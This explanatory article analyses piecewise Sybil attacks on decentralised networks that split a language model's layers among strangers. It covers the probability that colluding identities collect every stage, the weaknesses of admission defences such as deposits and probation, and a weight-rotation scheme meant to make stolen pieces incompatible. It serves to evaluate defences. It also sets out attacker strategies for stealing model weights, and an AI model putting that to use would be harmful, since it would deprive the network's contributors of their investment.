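# Sybil attacks on decentralised AI networks and the piecewise reconstruction of models

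## How a model is split among strangers, and what an attacker could gain

A decentralised AI network trains or runs a large neural network on computers that belong to many different people and communicate over the ordinary internet. A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer transforms its input using tables of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. Anyone who has all the weights and knows how the layers are arranged has the model. Few private computers have enough memory for a large model, so some networks give each computer only a few layers, which leaves no participant with the complete model.

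A participant who wants the whole model can try to collect its layers piece by piece, for instance by joining many times under different names. Security researchers call one actor's use of many identities a Sybil attack. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, call it a piecewise Sybil attack when the goal is to assemble a whole model. They work at Pluralis Research, a company that builds decentralised AI networks, and they designed both a defence against the attack and the tests of that defence.

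### One input, four computers

A language model with 32 layers and 8 billion weights can be split into four stages, each a block of eight consecutive layers. Each stage goes to a different node, which is one computer in the network. The first node gets layers 1 to 8, the second gets layers 9 to 16, and so on. When a user types a five-word prompt, the first node turns each word into a list of, say, 4,096 numbers, runs its layers on the lists and sends the result, about 20,000 numbers, to the second node. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The second and third nodes each run their own layers on the activations they receive and pass on a new set of the same size. The fourth node finishes the computation by producing a score for every possible next word.

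If X₀ is the prompt and θᵢ stands for the weights of stage i, each node computes Xᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ₋₁; θᵢ), and the model as a whole is f₄(f₃(f₂(f₁(X₀)))). Each node needs only its own 2 billion weights and the activations from the previous stage.

During training, the last node compares its prediction with the word that actually came next, and an error signal passes back through the stages, from 4 to 1. Each node uses that signal to adjust the weights it holds. Some networks, such as the one in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), put a relay between the stages, but still only activations and error signals pass from one stage to the next.

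Engineers call this pipeline parallelism, and they developed it to save memory, not for secrecy. *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) cut a model into 128 parts to fit 83.9 billion weights onto chips that could each train only about 280 million without the method. The chips did not need especially fast connections because only activations cross the cuts. Home internet connections are far slower, and Avraham and colleagues had to shrink the traffic between stages about a hundredfold to make it fit.

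Data parallelism, the other common way to share the work, divides the training examples but not the model. Each participant trains a full copy of the model on a different batch and regularly combines its results with everyone else's. As Long (2024) points out in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, a single bad actor already has the entire model, so there is nothing to reconstruct. Each participant also needs a machine that can hold the whole model. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) consider this impractical for models with billions of weights in decentralised settings.

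Large networks combine the two methods. They keep R replicas of every stage, each on its own node, so that more machines can share the load and a stage stays available when one of its nodes drops out. A model with S stages has R × S slots to fill. C is the number of nodes in the network, including those waiting for a slot, and p is the share of them that an attacker controls. T is the length of an attack in time steps. Long and colleagues propose a defence that repeatedly scrambles the weights so that pieces from different moments do not fit together. In that defence, a time step is the interval between two scramblings.

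With S = 4 and R = 50, there are 200 slots. If the network has C = 250 nodes and the attacker runs five of them, p is 5/250, or 0.02. All 50 replicas of a stage hold the same weights, so the attacker needs only four of the 200 slots, one in each stage, to get the whole model. Keeping the weights takes no skill, because a node has to load those of its stage before it can compute anything, and in the plain arrangement nothing stops its owner from saving the file and leaving.

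### Many identities, one owner

The term "Sybil attack" dates from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which examined systems that spread work over many machines for protection. Some of these systems break a task into fragments so that no single machine receives too much information. Splitting a model offers the same protection. This protection fails when machines that look separate have the same owner.

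Douceur started from the fact that a computer receives only messages from a stranger. A trusted authority can vouch that each identity belongs to a different party. Without one, he argued, the only direct way to prove that two identities are distinct is to have them complete a task that one party could not perform alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. Such a test measures resources, so a party with fifty times the computing power of the weakest member the network would admit can pass as fifty members.

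The system also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise, one party can reuse the same machine to pass the test repeatedly under different names. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers makes the problem worse, because once an attacker has enough identities to supply the required number of vouchers, those identities can admit any number of others.

Without an authority, only resource tests limit the number of identities. These tests would need machines of nearly equal power and simultaneous testing across the whole system, and Douceur thought neither was realistic at large scale. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which sorted 90 papers, found no general solution, and resource testing was the most common proposal.

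Long and colleagues rely on such a test, requiring each participant to prove possession of at least one machine that can run a stage. This limits the attacker in the example, who has five graphics cards, to five slots at a time, however many names they use. It does much less against a patient attacker. Someone who holds stage 2 today, leaves, and returns tomorrow under a new name will pass both times, because they have a real graphics card on both days.

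An attacker does not always need false names. If the network lets one participant run nodes in several stages, the attacker can do so openly. False names become useful when the network limits each participant to a single stage, a rule that Long and colleagues suggest as an option, or when it records which parts of the model each participant has already held.

Suppose that four real people, with one graphics card each, hold the four stages and agree to swap files. They end up with exactly what the lone attacker would have. A passport check would stop one person using four names, but not these four. Colluders do have to find and trust one another, which is a real obstacle, but the network does not control it. Long and colleagues count both cases as one coalition with one share p. This is correct for the arithmetic, but it hides the fact that identity checks lower p only when the identities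 are false. A defence against colluders must act on the pieces themselves.

Attackers can also use Sybil identities for sabotage, which is a separate problem. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, study attackers who use false nodes to spread a corrupted model through a network whose members exchange whole models. Dolatabadi and colleagues study pipeline nodes that send false activations or error signals to the next stage, and detect them by looking for values that stray too far from the running average. An attacker who is collecting pieces of a model has every reason to compute correctly, since a node that fails such checks loses its slot, so inspecting the node's work will not reveal the attacker.

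An attacker can also make an approximate copy of a model without joining the network. Anyone who can query the model can collect its answers and train an imitation on them. Long and colleagues trace this line of attack from Tramèr and colleagues, who copied models through public prediction services in 2016, to Carlini and colleagues, who in 2024 recovered one layer of a commercial language model with a limited number of queries. Hiding the weights from participants does not prevent this, because a network that sells answers has to give them out. Piecewise reconstruction, when it works, yields the original weights rather than an imitation.

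### Why hide the weights from the people who train them

A company that trains a model on its own machines can keep the weights there and charge for answers. In a decentralised network, the weights have to be on machines that belong to the contributors. Long, who founded Pluralis, argued for keeping the weights secret in his 2024 essay. Training a large model is expensive, and he expects that volunteers will never supply enough computing power for the largest ones. Contributors therefore need a return, and he would give them shares in the model in proportion to their work. Those shares are worth something only if customers have to go through the network to use the model.

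Anyone with a full copy of the model can use it without paying the contributors who trained it. *A Third Path* (Long, 2025) explains that the holder could compress the model, run it in one data centre and sell the same answers for less, or use it in private. If a given amount of text costs $1.00 to generate, the contributors must charge more, say $1.50, to recover what they spent on training. The holder of a copy spent nothing on training and makes a profit at $1.05. Economists call the producer's difficulty in recovering its investment the appropriability problem. They call a good excludable to the degree that its producer can shut out people who do not pay.

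The argument is weaker as a case for hiding weights in general. A sponsor could pay contributors a fixed rate for their computation and then publish the model, leaving nothing to steal. Long considers this and objects that somebody must raise the capital first, that small cross-border payments are slow and expensive, and that contributors paid per unit of computation have no stake in whether the model turns out well. He also mentions BLOOM, a public model that more than 1,000 researchers designed and trained centrally in a 117-day run for about €3 million, and complains that grant-givers set the direction of such projects. These drawbacks are serious, but they don't make sponsorship impossible. Secrecy is necessary for networks that pay contributors from the model's income. Both essays are advocacy by the founder of a company that depends on the conclusion, and neither tests how contributors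 or customers would behave.

Long and colleagues concede that if nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can inspect them for safety or disable them. That could suit people who want to run a harmful service without fear of a takedown.

### The excludability ratio

Since a thief may get part of a model, or pieces that do not fit, protection is a matter of degree. Long and colleagues measure it with the excludability ratio:

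excludability ratio = compute the attacker needs to obtain an equivalent model ÷ compute needed to train the model from scratch

The two models are "equivalent" if their performance differs by no more than a tolerance fixed in advance. The tolerance could be half a point of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. The attacker's side of the fraction includes the computing power used to take part in the network and for any training afterwards.

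If the network with 200 slots trains for 50 days with one graphics card in each slot, training takes 200 × 50 = 10,000 card-days. An attacker who runs five cards for 20 days and obtains all four stages in compatible states has used 100 card-days, a ratio of 0.01. If the attacker obtains only three stages, holds them fixed, and needs another 2,900 card-days to train a substitute for the fourth, the total is 3,000 card-days and the ratio is 0.3. Someone who takes nothing and trains the same model independently from open code and data uses the full 10,000 card-days, a ratio of 1.

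How high the ratio has to be depends on who is attacking. In a 2024 essay, Long promised models that no group could extract without spending more computing power than training takes, which means a ratio above 1. The 2026 paper sets a lower threshold, arguing that anything above 0.1 is very likely beyond individual attackers and coalitions because a tenth of an enormous cost is still enormous. That is plausible for a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In the example, however, a tenth is 1,000 card-days, or 20 cards for 50 days, which a small firm could rent.

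The example is not unrealistically small, either. In the run that Avraham and colleagues describe, 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, helped to train a model of 8.6 billion weights in 40 days. Not all of them worked for the whole run, so they supplied at most 13,200 machine-days, excluding the operator's own nodes. A ratio therefore has to be read together with the number of machine-days it represents.

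The definition also assumes that the attacker uses the best possible attack. Experimenters can test only the attacks they think of, and a more efficient one would lower the ratio, so the ratio they report is an upper bound on the true one.

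## The probability that a coalition collects every piece

If splitting the model is a network's only protection, an attacker who has held every stage at least once has the whole model. Long and colleagues derive the probability of this in an appendix, assuming that the network randomly reassigns nodes to slots at every time step. Nothing scrambles the weights in this case, so a time step is one round of assignments.

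### From one slot to the whole model

Each slot goes to one of the attacker's nodes with probability p and to somebody else's with probability 1 − p. A stage has R replicas, so the attacker misses all of them in one round with probability (1 − p)^R and holds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^R

After T rounds, the network has made RT draws for that stage. The attacker keeps a copy of everything, so one hit is enough, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^(RT). The attacker needs such a hit for all S stages:

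P(all stages) = [1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S

Suppose a model has 32 stages with 10 replicas each, which makes 320 slots. The pool contains 10,000 nodes and the attacker owns ten of them, so p is 0.001. In any one round, the attacker has just under a 1 per cent chance of holding a given stage. The ten nodes fill 0.32 slots per round on average, so in most rounds the attacker holds no stages.

Long and colleagues then simplify the formula to (pRT)^S, using the fact that 1 − (1 − x)^a is close to ax when ax is small. This approximation overestimates the probability and works only while pRT is far below 1. In the example, pRT reaches 1 after 100 rounds.

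| Rounds (T) | Stages held, on average | Chance of all 32, full formula | Chance by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.6 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 | 20.2 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| 200 | 27.7 | 0.01 | above 1 |
| 300 | 30.4 | 0.20 | above 1 |
| 500 | 31.8 | 0.81 | above 1 |
| 1,000 | 32.0 | 0.999 | above 1 |

The paper gives the condition for the shortcut but also uses it where the condition fails, in the remark that even a small p can ensure success once T is about 1/(pR). Here 1/(pR) is 100 rounds, when the attacker's true chance of having every piece is about four in ten million. The chance reaches one half only after 384 rounds. The main conclusion still holds, since an attacker with enough rounds gets everything, but anyone who used 1/(pR) to judge how long a network is safe would underestimate the time by a factor of almost four.

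### Why the last stages take longest

The gap comes from what mathematicians call the coupon collector's problem. Someone who collects a set of 32 cards from random packets gets new ones quickly at first and then mostly duplicates. When the attacker in the example still needs all 32 stages, almost any placement helps, and the first new stage arrives after about four rounds. When only one stage is missing, the chance of finding it is 1 per cent per round, so it takes another 100 rounds on average. The second-to-last takes 50, the one before that 33, and the total is about

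100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/32) ≈ 406 rounds

Collecting the last four stages takes half of that time. The sum in brackets grows roughly as ln S, the natural logarithm of the number of stages, which is about 3.5 for 32 stages. After T rounds, the attacker is still missing an average of about S × e^(−pRT) stages. This average falls to one when T = ln S/(pR), or 347 rounds, when the attacker has a 36 per cent chance of holding the full set. That chance rises from 1 per cent at 200 rounds to 99 per cent at about 800.

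The attacker's work can also be measured in placements, where one placement is one node holding one slot for one round. An attacker who could choose its slots would need 32 placements to see all 32 stages. Under random assignment, it needs about 130 on average, or about four times as many.

Networks could differ widely from this example. Long and colleagues expect p to lie between 0.00001 and 0.01, R between 3 and 100, and S between 10 and 100. With the values most favourable to the attacker (p = 0.01, R = 100, S = 10), a coalition needs about three rounds on average to collect every piece. With the least favourable values (p = 0.00001, R = 3, S = 100), it needs about 170,000. They also say that T can run to millions or billions of rounds. In one of their measurements, they change the transforms every 30 seconds. At that interval, a million rounds would last almost a year and a billion would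 last 950 years, so the upper figure has little practical meaning.

After 200 rounds, the attacker in the example has only a 1 per cent chance of having the full model, but holds about 28 of the 32 stages. The formula counts this as a failure, though the incomplete model may still be valuable, depending on how much it costs to train substitutes for the missing four stages.

### What the assumptions hide

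Random assignment needs a source of randomness that no member can steer, and a network without a central operator has to produce it jointly. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) describes a coin-tossing protocol in which every participant broadcasts three numbers and attackers can neither predict nor influence the result. The paper uses the protocol to choose whose work to check, but the same kind of draw could assign slots. If an attacker could steer the draw, all ten nodes in the example could take slots in stages the attacker still lacked every round, and the full set would be complete after four rounds instead of about 406.

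Long and colleagues also have the network hide which stage a node has received. This would not hinder an attacker much. In the unprotected case, all replicas of a stage hold the same weights, so the attacker can recognise duplicates by comparing files, but still has to work out the order of the stages.

The least realistic assumption is that the network redraws all nodes in every round. If an 8-billion-weight model has 32 stages and each weight takes two bytes, a stage is a file of about 500 megabytes, which takes 40 seconds to download on a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Redrawing every 30 seconds would therefore leave no time for work. At one round a day, 406 rounds take 13 months, compared with under three and a half hours at 30 seconds each.

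Constant redrawing would also be self-defeating, because an ordinary member with one node would pass through all 32 stages in about 4,060 rounds and could keep every file without using false names or planning an attack. An unprotected network therefore has good reason to leave nodes where they are, as Long and colleagues recommend. T is then the number of times an attacker manages to leave and rejoin at a different stage, rather than the number of rounds.

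They also assume that the pool is much larger than the number of slots, so they can treat the draws as independent. They justify this by pointing to blockchains, where valuable rewards attract many participants. A long queue also slows the attacker down. In the example, 9,680 of the 10,000 nodes are waiting at any moment, including nearly all of the attacker's. If the pool shrinks to 1,000 and the attacker still owns ten nodes, the average time falls from 406 rounds to about 41. If every node has a slot, the attacker makes ten placements per round and needs only about 13 rounds. A network would struggle to pay its members if 97 per cent of them were idle, but putting them all to work would remove most of this protection.

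Adding nodes to the network slows an attacker with a fixed number of machines only if it lengthens the queue or the nodes go into more stages. Suppose the pool grows tenfold to 100,000 nodes and the network uses the new nodes to run 100 replicas of each stage instead of ten. The attacker's share p drops to 0.0001, but each stage has ten times as many slots, so pR and the time to collect a full set stay the same.

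### Serving a finished model is the harder case

Pieces collected in different rounds of training often don't fit together as one model, although the formula assumes they do. Each round changes the weights in all stages together, and early rounds change them a lot. A copy of stage 3 from the first day may be useless with a copy of stage 4 from the twentieth. Long and colleagues say that such weights go stale. They call inference, the use of a finished model to answer queries, the hardest case to protect because its weights never go stale.

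In the example, suppose that pieces from training fit together only if the attacker collects them within 100 rounds of each other. The chance of collecting a full set in any given stretch of 100 rounds is about four in ten million. A training run of 10,000 rounds contains 9,901 overlapping stretches of that length, and adding up their chances gives an upper limit of 0.4 per cent for the whole run. With a finished model, the attacker is practically certain to succeed over the same 10,000 rounds.

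In practice, pieces do not go stale all at once, and slightly outdated ones may fit well enough for a little extra training to repair them. Training also tends to end with small adjustments, so later pieces stay compatible for longer. If they fit for 400 rounds instead of 100, the chance in a single stretch rises to 55 per cent. Training therefore protects the model most early on, when it is worth least. An attacker can wait until training ends and then collect the stages for as long as the network keeps selling answers, which is how the contributors are meant to earn their money back.

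### What a new identity costs

If the network keeps every node at its stage, the attacker needs a new identity for each placement, or about 130 identities to see all 32 stages. The attack then costs roughly 130 times the price of an identity, which an honest participant pays only once. Admission rules try to exploit this difference, but they work only if the attacker actually has to pay for each identity.

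Designers have underestimated this probability before. Vanish made messages unreadable after a set time by encrypting them and scattering shares of the key across a distributed hash table, a store of data spread over many strangers' computers. The computers delete old data, so the key was supposed to disappear. *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) showed that an attacker could collect the shares before they expired by running many identities cheaply. The designers of Vanish had considered this attack and dismissed it as too expensive. Key shares were easier to gather than stages of a model because they are far smaller, but the designers of a splitting network could make the same mistake.

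**Proof of compute** limits how many identities an attacker can run at once, but not how many they can run over time. It may also cost the attacker little. A collector who does the assigned work correctly receives the same pay as everyone else, so the network covers some or all of the attack's cost. The excludability ratio counts the attacker's computation but not this income.

**Waiting periods.** Long and colleagues make new nodes wait two time steps and give preference to those that have waited longest. These rules support their scrambling defence, where a fast switch between stages is dangerous. A two-step delay barely hinders an attacker with no deadline. A one-week delay would hinder the attacker more. The ten machines in the example would need about 13 placements each, and so about 13 weeks of waiting, while an honest newcomer would wait only one week. But a waiting machine can do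 other paid work unless the network keeps testing it, and it can queue under several names if the network tests only on entry.

Long and colleagues add that an attacker who leaves and returns will probably gain nothing. If many nodes are waiting, another node fills the vacancy, and if few are, the returning node is likely to land in the slot it just left. This argument is convincing for an attacker who returns quickly, but a patient attacker can stay away until the ordinary turnover of honest participants opens the slots it needs.

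A network can require each identity to lock up a deposit. If it returns the money when the node leaves, the attacker can reuse the same sum. With a deposit of $1,000 and ten machines, $10,000 is enough for the whole attack. If the network holds each deposit for a year after departure, an attacker who wants to finish within that year needs $130,000. The attacker still gets it all back and loses only the interest. At 5 per cent, that is $6,500 for the year after departure, plus interest for the time the nodes spend in the network.

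A deposit penalises an attacker only if the network can confiscate it, which requires evidence of an offence, and copying a file on one's own computer leaves none. Even visible offences are hard to punish when an attacker has many identities. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2026) considers blockchain networks in which members pledge deposits to support several services and lose them if they cheat. An attacker can split the money between two names and cheat with only one, which keeps the rest safe, or cheat with several names together. The paper proves that no confiscation rule can prevent both. The theorem concerns a different kind of network, but it is a reason not to assume that deposits are a general defence against false names.

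**Limits per participant.** If identity checks were reliable, limiting each participant to one stage would stop a lone attacker from collecting the whole model, however many machines they ran or however long they stayed. But Werthenbach and Pouwelse note that admission controls often add friction or depend on invitations, which can slow a network's adoption. That matters for a network that needs thousands of strangers' computers.

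### Earning trust through honest work

Gorbunov and colleagues propose a more elaborate way to require resources for each identity. They wanted to prevent sabotage of data-parallel training, in which each participant computes gradients, the proposed changes to the model's weights, and dishonest participants can ruin the result by sending false ones. The basic method starts with a fixed list of participants, has randomly chosen members recompute the work of others, and bans anyone whose gradients are wrong. In a test on 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, it removed all 31 within 100 to 150 training steps.

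A banned attacker could return under a new name, so newcomers start on probation. A newcomer computes gradients like everyone else and publishes a signed fingerprint of each result, but the others leave those gradients out of the model. Randomly chosen members check some of the gradients by recomputing them. The newcomer becomes trusted after k approved checks but has to keep reporting afterwards, since one missing or wrong fingerprint means a ban. To stop an attacker from flooding the network with applicants, the number of newcomers on probation may not exceed half the number of trusted members, and the rest wait in a queue.

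The arithmetic discourages splitting one machine between two names. If the machine does the work of the first identity a fraction q of the time and that of the second the rest of the time, the expected number of identities that survive k checks is

q^k + (1 − q)^k

For k above 1, the expected number of surviving names is largest when q is 0 or 1, which means putting all the work behind one name. With k = 10, an even split lowers the expected number from 1 to 0.002. The chance that both names survive is then about one in a million, and it falls further as k grows.

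Gorbunov and colleagues prove that training succeeds against a fixed group of saboteurs, but they offer the probation system only as a heuristic, with no such guarantee against Sybil attacks. Dishonest members can approve each other without doing the checks and spend the time they save on extra identities. A banned attacker can always earn trust again. Getting ten approvals from honest checkers takes about 111 steps of work in a network of 100 members, with ten checks per step and a tenth of the members dishonest.

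A collector of stages would pass this probation easily, because the system catches wrong gradients and the collector's are right. If a network that splits the model used the same probation, newcomers would need a stage's weights to compute real gradients, so they would receive the piece before they had earned any trust. The network could instead give them practice work on a dummy stage. With the figures above, 130 identities would then need about 14,400 steps of honest computation, which the attacker could spread over several machines. That would be a real burden, but every honest newcomer would also have to do 111 steps of work that trains nothing.

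### Colluders with real names

Identity checks do not stop separate people from pooling their files, and the other admission rules do little more to prevent it. Each colluder has a machine, pays one deposit and goes through one waiting period, like any other member. A limit of one stage per participant does not hinder them either, because each needs only one.

Random assignment still hinders colluders. If each one holds a single random stage and cannot change it, the coupon collector calculation applies to people instead of rounds, and covering 32 stages takes about 130 people on average. A group of that size is hard to assemble in secret. An open offer to buy files would be easier, since the buyer needs only one seller per stage and each stage has ten holders.

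The formula for a single round also applies here if p is the share of members willing to hand over their files. With 32 stages and 10 replicas, a willing share of 10 per cent gives a chance of about one in a million that every stage has a seller. At 30 per cent, the chance is 40 per cent. With 50 replicas, a willing share of 10 per cent already gives a chance of 85 per cent. Long and colleagues assume an honest majority and concede that security weakens as the dishonest share grows. These figures show that an honest majority is far from enough to secure an unprotected network. Security depends mainly on their stronger assumption, that no coalition comes close to the computing power the network needs. An open market in files could break that assumption without anyone buying a machine.

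Using fewer replicas would make a full set harder to collect. With three per stage, and 30 per cent of people willing to join the coalition, the chance of a full set is about one in 700,000, although the network would lose a stage whenever the three nodes holding it failed together. The benefit shrinks as people come and go, because those who leave can keep their files. Once each of the three slots has changed hands three times, each stage has had twelve holders, and the chance rises to 64 per cent, provided that the old copies are still compatible with the new ones.

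## Changing the weights over time so that old and new pieces do not fit

Saved stages are useful to an attacker only if they fit together. Ordinary training makes old copies incompatible with newer ones, but this effect weakens as training slows down. Unextractable Protocol Models, a scheme by Long and colleagues, creates this mismatch deliberately by having neighbouring nodes regularly scramble their weights in a way that leaves the model's output unchanged. A participant can still save every file that reaches their machine, but files from different times do not form a working model. Cryptographers use a related idea when they refresh the shares of a secret. Because the scheme acts on the pieces, it applies equally to one person using many identities and a group of people using their real ones.

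### Scrambling the weights without changing the output

Suppose the boundary between two stages carries a single number. The first stage ends by multiplying it by 3 and the second begins by multiplying it by 5, so together they multiply it by 15. If the first node doubles its weight to 6 and the second halves its to 2.5, the product is still 15. But anyone who combines the new first weight with the old second weight gets 30.

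A real boundary carries lists of thousands of numbers, and the weights are matrices, which are tables that turn one list into another. Let V be the last weight matrix of the first stage and U the first weight matrix of the second. If H is the list that reaches V, the two nodes together compute HVU. At each time step, they change their weights as follows:

1. They insert an identity matrix I, which leaves every list as it is, between the two weight matrices. HVU becomes HVIU, which has the same value.
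2. The first node draws a random invertible matrix M, the transform, and computes its inverse M⁻¹. The inverse undoes M, so MM⁻¹ = I and the product is now HVMM⁻¹U.
3. The first node sends the pair to the second. It then replaces V with VM, and the second node replaces U with M⁻¹U.
4. Both nodes delete M and M⁻¹.

The second node now receives HVM instead of HV, and its new weights cancel the M, so the rest of the model runs as before. The two weight matrices keep their size, and neither contains M as a separate part that someone could remove.

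At the next time step, the nodes apply a new transform on top of the old one. After t steps, the first stage holds VM(1)M(2)…M(t) and the second holds M(t)⁻¹…M(2)⁻¹M(1)⁻¹U. The nodes do the same at every other boundary in the model, using separate random matrices for each.

At least one side of the boundary must have a real weight matrix. If the other side has none, the node can add an identity matrix there to absorb the transforms. If both sides were identity matrices, an attacker could delete them and recover the original model. Long and colleagues also give versions of the procedure for convolutions, which image models use, and for recurrent networks.

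### Two stages that are 120 degrees apart

If the boundary carries two numbers, they can be drawn as an arrow, and a transform can rotate that arrow. Suppose the nodes choose rotations of 30°, 50° and 70° in the first three time steps.

| Time step | New rotation | Total rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 30° |
| 2 | 50° | 80° |
| 3 | 70° | 150° |

An attacker copies the first stage at step 1 and the second stage at step 3. The first stage turns its output by 30°, but the second is built to undo a turn of 150°, so the two pieces are 120° apart. If the original activations are (1, 0), the first stage sends (0.87, 0.50). The second stage turns this back by 150° and continues with (−0.50, −0.87), which is very different from the input it was trained on.

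To make the pieces fit, the attacker has to insert the missing turn of 120°. Long and colleagues call this the bridge matrix. For a first stage from step t and a second from a later step t′, it is the product of all the transforms in between:

M(t+1)M(t+2)…M(t′)

The attacker knows the 70° rotation, because their node received it at step 3. They also know the 30° rotation from step 1, but this doesn't help, since both pieces already include it. They had no node at this boundary at step 2, so they don't know the 50° rotation. If they insert only the 70° rotation, the second stage works with (0.64, −0.77), which is still 50° off.

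If the attacker had copied the second stage at step 2, the bridge would have been the 50° rotation alone, and their node would have received it. The network therefore makes every new node wait two time steps before it starts work, so that a machine cannot leave one stage and enter the next at the following step. If the weights change every 30 seconds, the wait is one minute. The delay applies to each machine separately, so a coalition can still have machines in neighbouring stages at the same time.

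If activations were lists of two numbers, an attacker could find the missing angle by trying all 360 degrees. The activations of Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models in the paper, are lists of 2,048 numbers. A rotation of such a list has about 2.1 million independent angles, which is too many to guess. An attacker could still try to calculate the bridge from the activations or retrain the mismatched pieces until they fit. The designers tested both attacks.

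### Why the transforms are rotations

The construction works with any invertible matrix in principle, but Long and colleagues prefer orthogonal ones. These are rotations and reflections, which can change a vector's direction but not its length. A node can compute the inverse of an orthogonal matrix just by swapping its rows and columns.

Orthogonal matrices also work with normalisation, a step that rescales the activations between the blocks of a language model. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced a common version called RMSNorm, in which the node divides a list by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a learned number, its gain. The root mean square of (3, 4) is 3.54, so the division gives (0.85, 1.13). The node normalises the activations after they arrive and before they reach U, so M⁻¹ can cancel M only if normalisation preserves the effect of M.

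A rotation does not change the root mean square, so the division gives the same result as before, only rotated. For example, if M turns (3, 4) by 90° into (−4, 3), the root mean square is still 3.54. The gains are a problem because each one belongs to a fixed position in the list. With gains of 2 and 1, (3, 4) becomes (6, 4), which the rotation turns into (−4, 6). Rotating first gives (−4, 3), which the gains turn into (−8, 3). The designers avoid this by multiplying the gains into U in advance, a step that *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) uses rotations for a different purpose, to hide a user's text from the server that runs the model. It replaces the separate gains with a single one for the whole list, and reports that perplexity rises by only 0.4 per cent after fine-tuning.

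Transforms that stretch the list need an extra matrix. Long and colleagues place it inside the root-mean-square calculation, where it cancels the stretching before the node measures the length. They multiply each new M⁻¹ into this matrix, so if it started as an identity matrix, it would be a complete record of the transforms so far. They start it as a random orthogonal matrix to hide that record.

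Older models often use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the list from every entry. This step treats the direction in which all entries are equal differently from all others, so a rotation changes the result. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) shows how to convert such a model to RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into the preceding weights.

*SliceGPT* is also the best independent evidence that the algebra is sound. It proves that an orthogonal matrix can be folded through an entire RMSNorm transformer, the standard type of language model, without changing the output. Ashkboos and colleagues used this to shrink models with up to 70 billion weights. They rotated each model only once and did not consider an attacker, so their work does not show that thousands of successive rotations are harmless or that rotated weights are hard to reassemble.

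The designers draw each matrix M uniformly from all orthogonal matrices, so an attacker who sees a rotated matrix MW has no reason to prefer one M over another. In their simulations, the scrambled weights were almost perpendicular to the originals, so a single transform changes them about as much as a random replacement of the same size would. But a rotation keeps the singular values of a weight matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches lists in its main directions. Two scrambled copies of the same finished stage therefore have the same singular values, which an attacker could probably use to tell that they come from the same place in the model. Yukhimchuk and colleagues warn that their own rotations leave lengths and distances visible and are not cryptographic protection.

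### Rounding errors add up

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so each transform leaves a small rounding error in the weights. How fast the errors grow depends on the condition number of the transform, its largest stretch divided by its smallest, which is exactly 1 for an orthogonal matrix. Long and colleagues derive the following limit on the relative error after n orthogonal transforms:

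relative error ≲ n × d × u × κ

Here d is the length of the list, u is the rounding error of a single number and κ is the condition number of the original weights. The paper uses 1,000 for both d and κ. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, u is about 10⁻⁸, and after 10,000 transforms the error limit is 100, or 10,000 per cent. The theory therefore guarantees nothing at this precision, though the actual error may be smaller because the formula assumes that all errors add up in the worst possible way.

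With 64-bit numbers, u is about 10⁻¹⁶ and the limit falls to one in a million. Each node therefore keeps a 64-bit master copy of its weights on disk and applies all transforms to it. It computes with a fresh lower-precision copy, so the coarse rounding happens once and does not build up. Accumulated rounding errors matter mainly for a finished model, since training keeps correcting small errors.

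If the transforms stretch the list even slightly, the limit grows exponentially with the number of transforms. The mildest stretching the designers try has a condition number of up to 1.02. After 100 transforms, the limit is about three times as high as for rotations, and after 1,000 it is about 25 million times as high. The designers still consider stretching because they expect it to make scrambled weights harder to repair by retraining.

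### Training needs an optimiser that ignores rotations

A training network changes its weights constantly, and these changes must also be compatible with the scrambling. For each weight matrix, a node computes a gradient G, which is the proposed change, and an optimiser turns G into the actual update. The simplest optimiser, gradient descent, multiplies the gradient by a small number η and subtracts the result, so V becomes V − ηG.

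When an orthogonal matrix M turns the weights V into VM, the gradient G becomes GM. A gradient descent step then produces VM − ηGM, which equals (V − ηG)M, so the nodes end up with the same weights whether they scramble before or after training. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) calls an optimiser with this property rotation equivariant.

With transforms that stretch, the two orders give different results. A node could correct for this, but it would have to store the product of all past transforms. As Long and colleagues point out, this product is what someone would need to undo the scrambling.

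They use an optimiser called Muon, which keeps a running average of past gradients, called momentum. Any matrix can be written as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. Muon removes the stretch from the momentum and uses the result as the update, so the update is equally strong in all directions. If M rotates the momentum, it rotates the update in the same way, so the node only has to apply M to the stored momentum at each time step. In practice, Muon removes the stretch approximately, using a few rounds of matrix multiplication. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that the approximate update also rotates with the momentum.

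Adam, long the usual optimiser for language models, stores some values that a node cannot convert when the weights are rotated. These are the average squares of each gradient entry, and Adam makes smaller updates where the average is large. Suppose a gradient is (4, 3), so Adam stores (16, 9), and the nodes then apply a rotation of 45°. The rotated gradient is (0.71, 4.95), with squares of 0.5 and 24.5. But Adam would also have stored (16, 9) for the gradient (4, −3), which the same rotation turns into (4.95, 0.71), with squares of 24.5 and 0.5. A node cannot tell from the stored squares which of these two results is correct.

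Restarting Adam after every transform would not solve the problem, because its updates would still depend on the choice of axes. For the gradient (4, 3), Adam's first update moves both weights by the same amount. If a rotation turns that gradient into (5, 0), the first update moves only one weight, and rotating that update back gives a different direction from the original update.

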